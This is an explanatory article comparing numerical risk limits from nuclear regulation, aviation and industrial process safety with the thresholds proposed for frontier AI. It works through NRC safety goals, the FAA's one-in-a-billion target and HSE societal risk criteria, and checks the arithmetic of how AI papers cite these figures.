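# Precedents from other industries cited in drafting frontier AI risk thresholds

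## Risk thresholds and how a precedent enters a draft

A risk threshold is a limit on the risk that an organisation or a society will accept from an activity, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works have used such limits for decades. In the last few years, governments and companies have tried to write comparable limits for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. They have few past accidents to learn from and little experience setting such limits. People who draft AI rules, or comment on them, therefore often point to older industries, including nuclear power, aviation, process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants) and biosafety (the containment of dangerous organisms in laboratories).

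*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews several industries and concludes that most safety regulators appear to have copied thresholds already in use elsewhere. Shipping regulators, for instance, wanted a figure for how much benefit must offset each expected death. They derived one from aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships. The source of that figure is on record, but with AI documents it is often harder to establish what, if anything, the drafters took from another industry.

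### Risk, capability and compute

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. A risk threshold sets the largest acceptable increase before anyone makes the estimate. For example, a threshold could cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

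A capability threshold is a model ability, set in advance, at which developers must add safety measures or stop work. A typical example is the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The threshold doesn't include a probability of harm. Its great practical advantage is that evaluators can test for the ability directly, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well prepared society is.

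A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model receives extra scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can measure computation easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a crude filter. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice warned, in a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that a threshold that once covered a handful of models might cover hundreds within a few years.

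Computation is a rough proxy for capability, and capability is a rough proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds to identify models worth examining and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards. They would use risk thresholds mostly to help set the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. A developer would first choose a risk threshold, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

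*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that frontier AI developers still mostly use capability thresholds, which often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. This matters for nearly every industrial precedent, because a figure from aviation or nuclear power is a probability of harm and most AI frameworks have no place for one. Applying such a figure requires a chain of estimates linking capabilities to the probability of harm, and that chain is the weakest part of the science.

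Practitioners also use these labels inconsistently. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used "risk thresholds" for what were capability thresholds under the definitions above. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) had to warn the 166 experts they surveyed that some practitioners count the matching safeguards as part of a capability threshold, while others count only the ability. All kinds of thresholds are risk acceptance criteria, a broader term for any rules for deciding whether a risk may be taken. Some of these rules are not numerical, such as the British duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

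### Individual and societal risk

Industrial regulators commonly apply two separate tests to the risk of death. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills a particular exposed person. Societal risk concerns how often single events kill many people.

*Reducing risks, protecting people*, the 2001 policy statement of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), contains limits for both individual risk and accidents that kill many people. For a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them, HSE set the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and it treated anything below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. For a major industrial site, it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

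An activity can easily pass the individual test and still fail the societal one. In a hypothetical example, 200,000 people live within reach of a toxic release from a chemical plant, all equally exposed. On average, a small leak kills one person once every 100 years, and a large leak kills 100 people once every 1,000 years. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 a year. Each person's risk is therefore about 1 in 1.8 million a year, which would be broadly acceptable under HSE's guideline.

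Safety engineers check the other test on an FN-curve, which plots the frequency F of events killing N or more people against N. For this plant the curve runs through these points:

| Deaths in one event | Events per 1,000 years at the plant | HSE's limit per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 11 | none stated |
| 2 or more | 1 | none stated |
| 50 or more | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 or more | 1 | none stated |
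| 101 or more | 0 | none stated |

At 50 deaths the plant is five times over the limit. The two tests disagree because they use different features of the same curve. Adding up the curve's height at every value of N from 1 to 100 gives 0.011 + (99 × 0.001) = 0.11, the expected deaths per year. Individual risk is that total divided by the number of people exposed, so it would be the same if the 110 deaths per thousand years happened one at a time. The societal test depends on the curve's height at 50, so it is sensitive to deaths that happen together.

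A plant can also exceed the individual risk limit when the societal limit does not apply. If a remote plant's only neighbours are a household of four, and an accident that would kill all four is expected once in 1,000 years, each of them faces ten times the permitted individual risk.

Most of the scenarios that worry drafters of frontier AI rules, such as biological attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure, would kill many people, so societal risk figures seem the natural ones to borrow. Industries agree least on these figures. Koessler and colleagues note that many regulators share the individual risk figure of one in a million a year, but the acceptable yearly likelihood of an event killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. HSE described its own limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense. It said its societal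 limit, the 50-death criterion, applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Software used worldwide has much less in common with a chemical works than a dam does, so the criterion may be even less suitable for AI.

### Marginal risk and safety cases

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the world without that model. The idea helps because many of the harms at issue, such as cyberattacks, would happen even without the model. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating this added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

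A marginal risk assessment then depends heavily on its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If every company compares its model with its rivals' latest releases, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising. A fixed limit from another industry does not have this weakness, which is one reason critics of marginal risk might want to adopt one.

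A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It presents the grounds for a decision and can be used with or without a numerical threshold.

### The documents

The first of the AI texts at issue is a set of voluntary commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, 2024).

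California's legislature debated SB 1047 in the same year. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter define tiers of systemic risk by model capabilities and may add risk estimates.

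California returned to the subject with SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Researchers have published proposals alongside these official texts since 2024, and some, including one by Koessler and colleagues, discuss figures from other industries at length.

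The Seoul commitments, the EU code and SB 53 all leave the choice of threshold to the developer. A probability borrowed from another industry would have to enter a draft through a company's own framework, or through a research proposal that a company or regulator later adopts.

### What a draft can borrow, and how anyone would know

Two questions apply to every precedent discussed below: what did the draft take, and what is the evidence that it took it?

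Borrowing a number for a draft is the easiest kind of borrowing to spot and probably the easiest to get wrong, because a limit means little without its scope. The US regulator of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which hardly changed the overall strictness. Someone who applied the older figure to a whole launch would have made the rule about three times as strict. Limits also depend on their unit of time. Aviation counts risk per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year, and an AI model has no obvious equivalent of either.

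It is standard industrial practice to estimate a risk, compare it with a limit fixed in advance, and, if the risk is too high, add safeguards and estimate again. An AI developer can adopt this method while choosing entirely different limits, or while measuring capabilities instead of risk.

Sometimes only a word from a precedent enters a draft. The Seoul text uses "intolerable", which is also HSE's term for risks above its societal limit. HSE attaches a frequency and a number of deaths to the term, while the Seoul signatories may define their thresholds by capabilities alone, so the shared word is weak evidence of a shared standard.

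The best evidence that a draft borrowed a precedent is a text that names its source. Koessler and colleagues, for example, give the American aviation limit and cite the Federal Aviation Administration for it. The next best is a statement by someone who drafted the text or commented on it. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, write that two 2025 proposals, one by Campos and colleagues and one by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapted established practices from nuclear power and aviation. A drafter's account deserves more weight than a commenter's, because a comment submitted during drafting shows that someone urged the comparison, but not that the drafters accepted it. Both kinds of statement count as documented citations, as does a precedent named in the text itself.

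In the remaining cases, a draft only resembles a rule from another industry. Ziosi and colleagues observe that marginal risk is similar to a rule in European transport, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. They do not say that AI developers took the idea from the railways, and two groups of engineers could easily arrive at it separately. Drafts can also look alike because they draw on the same source. Both Koessler and colleagues and the EU AI Act define risk by the probability and severity of harm, a definition found in international safety standards that apply across industries.

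Similar figures can also wrongly suggest that one threshold was based on another. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people in a single incident, and HSE's societal criterion starts at 50 deaths. But the bill's definition gives no source for its figure and attaches no frequency to it, and 50 is a round number that could have been chosen independently.

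## Nuclear safety goals as a model for setting acceptable AI risk

American regulators licensed commercial reactors for years without stating in numbers how much risk they accepted. They required conservative designs, several layers of protection and a containment building, and on that basis judged that a plant posed "no undue risk" to the public. Until the government published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, nobody had a method for estimating the overall risk of an ordinary water-cooled reactor. In the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the numerical safety goals that AI researchers now cite. The NRC uses these goals to guide the writing of its rules and does not require individual plants to meet them.

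### Chauncey Starr's two bounds

In 1969 the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out what risks people already accept in return for the benefits of a technology. He measured the risk of death per hour of exposure and separated risks people choose from risks others impose on them. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, according to *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* (Cornwell and Meyer, 1997). Most neighbours of a nuclear plant have not chosen its risks, so by this reasoning a reactor has to meet the stricter standard for involuntary risks.

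Starr's approach treats past accident rates as evidence of what people find acceptable, but people may put up with a risk only because they don't know about it or can't avoid it.

Twelve years later, Starr proposed two risk figures for reactors in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981). The upper bound was 10^-4 deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, which Starr took to be the risk that people accept in routine living. The target for designers was 10^-8, which Starr described as about a hundredth of the minimal risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

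The two figures are 10,000 times apart because Starr wanted a margin for error. Engineers can't observe a plant's risk directly, so they have to calculate it from the design, and they may be badly wrong. If a designer aims at 10^-8 and is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the true risk is 10^-5, still well under the upper bound. A drafter who borrowed only the upper bound and let companies aim for it would lose that margin.

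Two 2025 publications convert the lower figure incorrectly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes it as 10^-8, "0.1 deaths/yr/million". The same conversion appears in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote for the NRC in 2025. But 10^-8 is 0.01 deaths a year per million people, so a limit based on the quoted conversion would be ten times looser than one based on the exponent.

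Starr was by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the electricity industry. The proposal relied heavily on plant owners' self-interest. A core melt ruins an expensive plant whether or not it hurts anyone outside, so owners might want a safer plant than the public would demand. That left the regulator to set criteria for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as remote siting and containment, and to check that owners acted in their own financial interest.

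Khlaaf and Myers West use Starr's bounds as an example in a passage about thresholds that came from democratic deliberation. But the bounds were one of several industry proposals, and the Commission adopted different limits after workshops and public comment.

### The trial goals of 1983 and the final goals of 1986

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the Commission to set safety goals. Two official inquiries told it to explain its safety philosophy better. According to the NRC history, the Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drew up the first trial set of goals in 1980.

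The committee paired each limit with a stricter goal and tried to address harm to society as well as to individuals. It capped delayed cancer deaths at 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, the low end of the 10 to 200 deaths it attributed to pollution from a coal plant with the same output. It also gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people soon after they happen.

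The Commission took up the committee's work but simplified it. It issued a trial version in 1983, for a two-year evaluation, and a final policy in August 1986. Both versions have the same two goals in words. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other risks. The numbers beneath those goals changed:

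| Subject | 1983 trial version | 1986 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Early death from a reactor accident | At most 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents, for the average person within 1 mile | Same |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant | At most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, within 50 miles | Same ratio, within 10 miles |
| Large-scale core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Omitted |
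| Spending on safety | $1,000 for each person-rem (a unit of collective radiation dose) avoided | Omitted |
| Large release of radioactivity | None | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, proposed for further study |

The limit on early deaths becomes a probability in one step. If all other accidents kill about 5 in every 10,000 Americans each year, then 0.1% of that risk is

0.001 × (5 × 10^-4) = 5 × 10^-7,

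or 1 in 2 million a year. Industry guidance from 2019, which the NRC has endorsed with clarifications, uses exactly this figure. It puts the cancer limit at 2 × 10^-6 a year, which corresponds to a background risk of 2 in 1,000.

The Commission chose the 0.1% figure by judgement, reasoning that people living near a plant would have no special concern about a risk that was such a small fraction of their other risks. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

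Neither limit depends on how many people an accident kills. The advisory committee made this point in 1985 about the cancer objective, which refers to "the population" but limits individual risk. In 1980 the committee had proposed giving extra weight to mass-casualty accidents, but the final American policy left this out. It states its societal goal in words, without a numerical limit such as an FN curve. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the policy to AI, where mass-casualty events are the main worry.

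### How core damage stands in for a neighbour's death

Engineers find it hard to design a pump or valve around the probability that someone a mile away will die. They can more easily estimate how often the reactor core will suffer severe damage. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of failures that could leave the core without cooling, estimate how often each would occur per year, and add the frequencies. The total is the core-damage frequency, expressed per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

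Two more steps connect core damage to the neighbour. Radioactive material has to escape from the containment building before people nearby can evacuate, and the release then has to kill the neighbour. With the benchmarks that the NRC came to use, the calculation is

10^-4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-7 a year.

Multiplying the frequency of core damage by the chance that a large early release follows gives the frequency of such releases. In 1997, NRC staff proposed a guideline of 10^-5 per reactor-year for this frequency. According to the NRC history, the staff used existing risk assessments to find a release frequency that would keep the risk of early death within the objective. By division, the guideline fits the objective if a large early release has about a 1 in 20 chance of killing the average person within a mile.

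The core-damage figure of 1 in 10,000 is well known, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left it out of its 1986 safety goal policy. In 1990 the Commission called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on accident prevention. Its staff later drafted a revision that would have put the figure back into the policy, but the Commission declined to issue it in 2001, and the 1986 policy remains unchanged. Citing 1 in 10,000 as an official safety goal is closer to the 1983 trial version than to the policy in force. This matters for AI because Koessler and colleagues and Khlaaf and Myers West both cite a 1983 NRC document.

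The Commission also tried and failed to establish a measure between core damage and death. In its 1986 policy, it proposed limiting the chance of a "large release" to one in a million per reactor-year but did not define the term. Staff tried defining it as a release big enough to cause at least one early death off-site, but found that this would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent.

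For example, if a release killed one of the 1,000 people living within a mile of a plant, and such releases happened once per million years, the average resident's risk would be one in a billion a year, 500 times below the limit. The Commission gave up on the definition in 1993, after years of work on a technology it understood well. People who want to define an intermediate warning sign for AI that corresponds to a chosen level of risk should probably expect at least as much trouble.

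### What the goals decide

The Commission has repeatedly refused to use the goals as a pass-fail test. It kept them out of licensing during the trial period. In 1990 it instructed its staff to use them "in a more generic sense and not to make specific licensing decisions", and NRC staff still quoted that instruction in a 2000 policy paper.

A plant must comply with the NRC's regulations, and the agency presumes that one that does is safe enough. The agency uses the safety goals to test whether the regulations are strict enough for plants as a group. The advisory committee had argued in 1987 for this arrangement, in which risk estimates for particular plants would serve as samples.

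The goals still have practical effects. If NRC staff want existing plants to add equipment that the rules don't already require, the staff must show that it would substantially increase protection. A change that cuts core-damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly qualifies, and the staff then weigh the benefit against the cost.

The main reason for not applying the goals to individual licences is that the risk estimates are uncertain. In 1990 the Commission said that the uncertainties were still too large for numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. The advisory committee had also said that the assessments mostly covered a plant's design and barely covered how well people ran it.

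Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators, unlike most industries, use risk thresholds to work out what safety measures are adequate. This is probably the most useful part of the nuclear precedent for AI. Koessler and colleagues propose setting capability thresholds in a similar way, so that an evaluator would check a model against a list of abilities, much as an inspector checks a plant against the regulations.

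Even a poor risk estimate can help in judging a rule, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten may still show that the rule is far too lax. If a company's permission to release a model depended on the same estimate, the company would have a strong incentive to produce a low one, a danger that Koessler and colleagues also raise.

The NRC already had extensive regulations and years of operating experience when it set its safety goals. By 1990 it could look at a sample of plant risk assessments and see that the plants did better than the health objectives. An AI regulator would have to derive its first rules from the goal, without a similar sample to show whether the rules achieved it.

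### Reactor comparisons in the AI debate

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has made the best-known numerical comparison. His earlier remarks had no numbers. At a London festival in September 2023, he defended talk of AI's dangers by saying that it is not "anti-physics" to warn that nuclear plants could explode without proper care (Fortune, 2023).

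In a December 2025 article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

Russell's starting figure is a thousand times stricter than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. By 1990 the industry had set itself a target of 1 in 100,000 for new designs, which the Commission praised but declined to make a requirement. Russell may have been thinking of the estimated risks for newer reactors, which are much lower than for existing ones, or of another country's rules.

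The ratio at the end also depends on an unstated estimate. For AI to be 100,000 times over a limit of 1 in 100 million, its risk would have to be about 0.1% a year. The same article quotes heads of AI companies who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, but it gives no period for those figures, so they can't simply be divided by a yearly limit.

Russell's conclusion mostly holds after these corrections. If the calculation started from the NRC's benchmark and the rest of the reasoning stayed the same, the acceptable chance of extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. A risk of 0.1% would exceed that by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The comparison supports the claim that the gap is very large, but its particular numbers are a poor basis for a legal limit. Russell has since made the request more general, asking governments at an AI summit in India to "set acceptable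 levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used a precedent from the atomic bomb rather than from nuclear reactors. He urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system, named after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists had considered whether a bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

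The history behind the name is doubtful. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physics work at Los Alamos, later rejected the idea that there had been any such probability, because the calculations had shown that the atmosphere could not ignite. Even so, the Trinity precedent has one advantage over the reactor goals, because Compton's figure applied to a single decision to go ahead, and an AI company faces much the same kind of decision when it starts a large training run or releases a model. But AI companies have no equivalent of the physics that let a few people settle the question on paper.

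Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, used the comparison to ask for ordinary safety regulation in the October 2023 TIME article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*. In the 2025 paper with Myers West, Khlaaf complained that people in the AI industry compare their technology with nuclear power but discard the risk thresholds that came with it. Khlaaf's precedent is the nuclear industry's whole system of assurance, so a wrong meltdown figure would weaken Khlaaf's argument less than it weakens Russell's.

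### Replacing the reactor-year and the neighbour

A frequency per reactor-year is useful because reactors are few, large and slow to build. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, proposed the 1 in 10,000 limit in 1981 with the expected number of reactors in mind. It wanted no more than about one accident as serious as Three Mile Island every several decades across the fleet. With 100 reactors, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year works out to an average of one such accident a century.

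Setting the limit per model-year, the obvious substitute for the reactor-year, would give a developer with ten released models ten times the allowance of a developer with one, even if the ten were slight variants of each other. A company can create models far more easily than a utility can build reactors. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people can also keep running copies for years after the developer withdraws its own.

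A reactor's accident risk grows roughly in proportion to its operating time. Counting uses of an AI model would not help much in measuring its risk, because one determined group could do enormous harm with a few queries among billions of harmless ones.

A risk limit would work better if it covered everything a developer does in a calendar year. This removes the incentive to split models up and matches how people talk about catastrophic risk. But someone would then have to divide an overall limit among competing companies. The NRC never had to do this explicitly, since its goals apply to each plant.

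The NRC's early-death objective is hard to adapt to AI because it defines who is at risk by where they live. It protects the average person within a mile of a nuclear plant's site boundary, and if nobody lives there, the NRC assumes that someone does. A mile makes sense for radiation because the danger of early death is greatest close to the plant. In the AI scenarios that worry drafters most, everyone is at risk wherever they live. For example, an engineered pathogen could harm someone who has never used AI and lives on a different continent from the company whose model helped to make it.

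The NRC's safety goal for people living near a nuclear plant is a yearly risk of early death of at most 5 in 10 million. Among 1,000 people living within a mile of a reactor, this allows one expected early death every 2,000 years. If a regulator applied the same goal to all 340 million Americans, it would allow 170 expected deaths a year. An AI-assisted attack that killed 1.7 million Americans would meet the goal if it happened no more than once in 10,000 years, because that averages at most 170 deaths a year.

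A 1 in 2 million chance each year that everyone dies would keep every person on Earth within the American goals' risk limit for people living near a nuclear plant. Russell's limits are 50 to 500 times stricter, and most people would probably agree that they should be. But the extra strictness has to come from a view about how bad it is to lose everyone at once, and the American goals contain no number for that.

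The nuclear safety goals also do not cover deliberate misuse. The 1983 policy excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the Commission saw no basis for measuring those risks, though it promised to keep them very low by other means. Many of the AI scenarios at issue, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help, also involve deliberate misuse. Applying the policy's percentages to them would extend the figures to a kind of risk that the Commission chose to exclude.

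## The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

AI researchers often cite aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour, as an example of a numerical safety limit. The figure comes from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for manufacturers of large aeroplanes. It applies separately to each way in which an aeroplane's systems could fail catastrophically, and the engineers who derived it assumed that there were about a hundred of these. Some AI documents mistakenly describe it as the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents.

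### What the FAA limits

American regulations require manufacturers to design an aeroplane's systems so that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and no single failure can cause one. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aeroplane and on people, such as the loss of all control over pitch. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

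The regulations define "extremely improbable" in words, as something that nobody expects to happen in the working life of all aeroplanes of a given type. The number is in a separate advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a 1988 edition. The circular interprets the term as an average probability "on the order of" 10^-9 per flight hour or less. It isn't binding, and a calculated probability up to three times higher can still pass. Less severe failures have looser limits: 10^-7 per hour for "hazardous" conditions, which can include a fatal injury, and 10^-5 for "major" ones, which can include lesser injuries.

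The severity scale stops at the loss of an aeroplane, so it has no category for the much larger disasters that worry drafters of AI rules. A failure that would kill two people has the same probability limit as one that would kill 500.

The numbers also leave out many causes of accidents. The FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. The analyst assumes the crew will do a task correctly if it is reasonable and the warning is clear. Separate rules cover engine parts that burst through their casing. The analysis includes outside events such as lightning and bird strikes but, like the nuclear safety goals, excludes sabotage.

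### Where the number comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s and for the general British requirements that followed. The FAA adopted their approach in 1982. The calculation has three steps:

1. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Problems with the aeroplane's systems caused about 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours.
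3. If about 100 different failure conditions could each cause such an accident, each may have a hundredth of that rate.

In figures, 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9.

The third step makes the overall target from the second usable by giving each failure condition a fixed share, so each team can check its own work. Without that share, an engineer working on the brakes couldn't tell whether the aeroplane met the limit of 10^-7 until colleagues had analysed every other system. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, issued a counterpart to the 1988 circular called *System Design and Analysis*, which says the figure of 100 failure conditions was chosen "arbitrarily". If an aeroplane had 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the target allows.

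According to the JAA, the aim was that systems in new designs should cause serious accidents no more often than systems had in the past. This is a modest standard that doesn't depend on how much risk passengers would accept. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Vertical, starts from a worse record of about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, and presents one systems accident per 10 million hours as the improvement regulators chose. The official histories are probably the better guide, but both accounts arrive at the same figure.

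The FAA warns that its probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It has kept them because aeroplanes designed using them have had an acceptable safety record.

### How AI documents describe the target

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a proposal for audits inside AI companies, contains an early use of the target in AI. It gives one in a billion "per use hour" as the maximum failure probability for critical aerospace systems. This is nearly correct, but the limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, and one system can have several. The paper also points out that risk in a complex system depends on the sum of many tiny probabilities, which is the reason for the third step in the British calculation.

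Koessler and colleagues use the aviation figure to explain what a risk threshold is. They correctly apply it to "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing", a phrase from the 1988 circular, but omit the word "each", so a reader could take the limit as a total for the aeroplane rather than for each failure condition. Ziosi and colleagues repeat the sentence in 2026, with attribution, to contrast aviation with AI developers' capability thresholds. The FAA had cancelled the 1988 edition by then, but the number had not changed.

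*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) misstates the figure's scope by presenting one in a billion flight hours as the FAA's limit on "the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents". The figure applies to each system failure condition separately, and it doesn't limit accidents caused by pilot error, weather or structural cracks. Henry Papadatos, one of the paper's lead authors, used the same wording in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). These citations therefore come from a small, overlapping group and are weak evidence that the AI field in general looks to aviation for its limits.

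The accident record rules out the broader reading. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* gives a worldwide rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. If an average flight lasts two and a half hours, that is one accident per 5 million hours, or 200 times the rate that Campos and colleagues say the FAA accepts. Even if only a tenth of those accidents were catastrophic, the rate would still be 20 times the supposed limit.

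Campos and colleagues and Papadatos both convert the target into one catastrophe per 114,155 plane-years. The calculation is

10^9 hours ÷ (24 × 365 hours per year) = 114,155 years.

The published conversion of a billion flight hours into years is arithmetically correct, but it assumes an aeroplane that flies continuously. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours, which is the average time before one failure condition occurs at the maximum permitted rate. For all 100 conditions together, the average is about 3,300 years, so the published conversion makes the target look roughly 34 times stricter than it is.

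### What the target permits across an industry

An industry operates thousands of aeroplanes at once, so across the whole fleet a catastrophic failure would occur far more often than once every 3,300 years. If airlines worldwide had 25,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the total would be 75 million flight hours a year. These are round numbers for illustration.

| What the rate covers | Rate per flight hour | Expected events a year in this fleet |
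|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition | 10^-9 | 0.075 (one in 13 years) |
| All 100 assumed conditions | 10^-7 | 7.5 |
| Serious accidents from all causes, at the historical rate behind the target | 10^-6 | 75 |

The 10^-9 limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the target leaves room for seven or eight catastrophic accidents a year from system failures alone. If the limit covered all catastrophic accidents together, it would allow one every 13 years. Airlines have far fewer than seven or eight a year, partly because many failure conditions are much less likely than the limit requires.

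A similar calculation for a single type of aeroplane shows how a design can meet the target and still have a catastrophe. The mathematics website MathPages uses a benchmark of 10 million flight hours, over which a failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per hour has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. If the design has 100 independent conditions at the limit, the chance that at least one happens is about 63%.

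Applying the aviation limit per "use hour", the unit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, would allow an alarming number of catastrophes from a popular AI product. If 500 million people each use a chatbot for one hour a week, they generate 26 billion use hours a year. A limit of 10^-9 per use hour would then allow 26 catastrophes a year from each failure condition. The limit seems strict in aviation because there are relatively few flight hours and a crash can kill only a limited number of people.

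### Why nobody can show such a rate by testing

Suppose engineers test a system for T hours and it never fails. If its true failure rate is 10^-9 per hour, the chance of seeing no failures is e^(-T × 10^-9). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 10^-9, they need to test until that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3 billion hours. One copy of the system, running continuously, would need about 342,000 years. A thousand copies would need 342 years, and the test would have to start over after any significant change to the design.

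The target is even harder to verify for software, because its failures come from mistakes present from the start rather than from wear. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded from their work at NASA that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They considered two shortcuts. Extrapolating from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs still required far too much testing. Running separately written programs side by side helps only to the extent that the programs fail independently, and two teams can easily misunderstand the same instruction in the same way.

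Bev Littlewood of City University in London took a similar view, writing in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

### How aviation manages without such a test

Manufacturers get to 10^-9 mainly by duplicating important equipment, so that a catastrophe requires several failures at once, and multiplying the estimated rates of the individual failures. Those rates are much higher, perhaps around one failure in 100,000 hours, so testing or experience can establish them.

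The FAA circular has a worked example with seven combinations of faults, any of which would cause the same catastrophe during a flight of two and a half hours. In one combination, a hidden fault arises four times per million hours and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present is about 0.004. A second failure then has to happen during the flight, with a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7. The chance of both is

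0.004 × (2.5 × 10^-7) = 10^-9 per flight.

The probabilities of all seven combinations add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per hour, which is just inside the target. But the design still fails, partly because the FAA separately caps the chance of such a hidden fault at 1 in 1,000.

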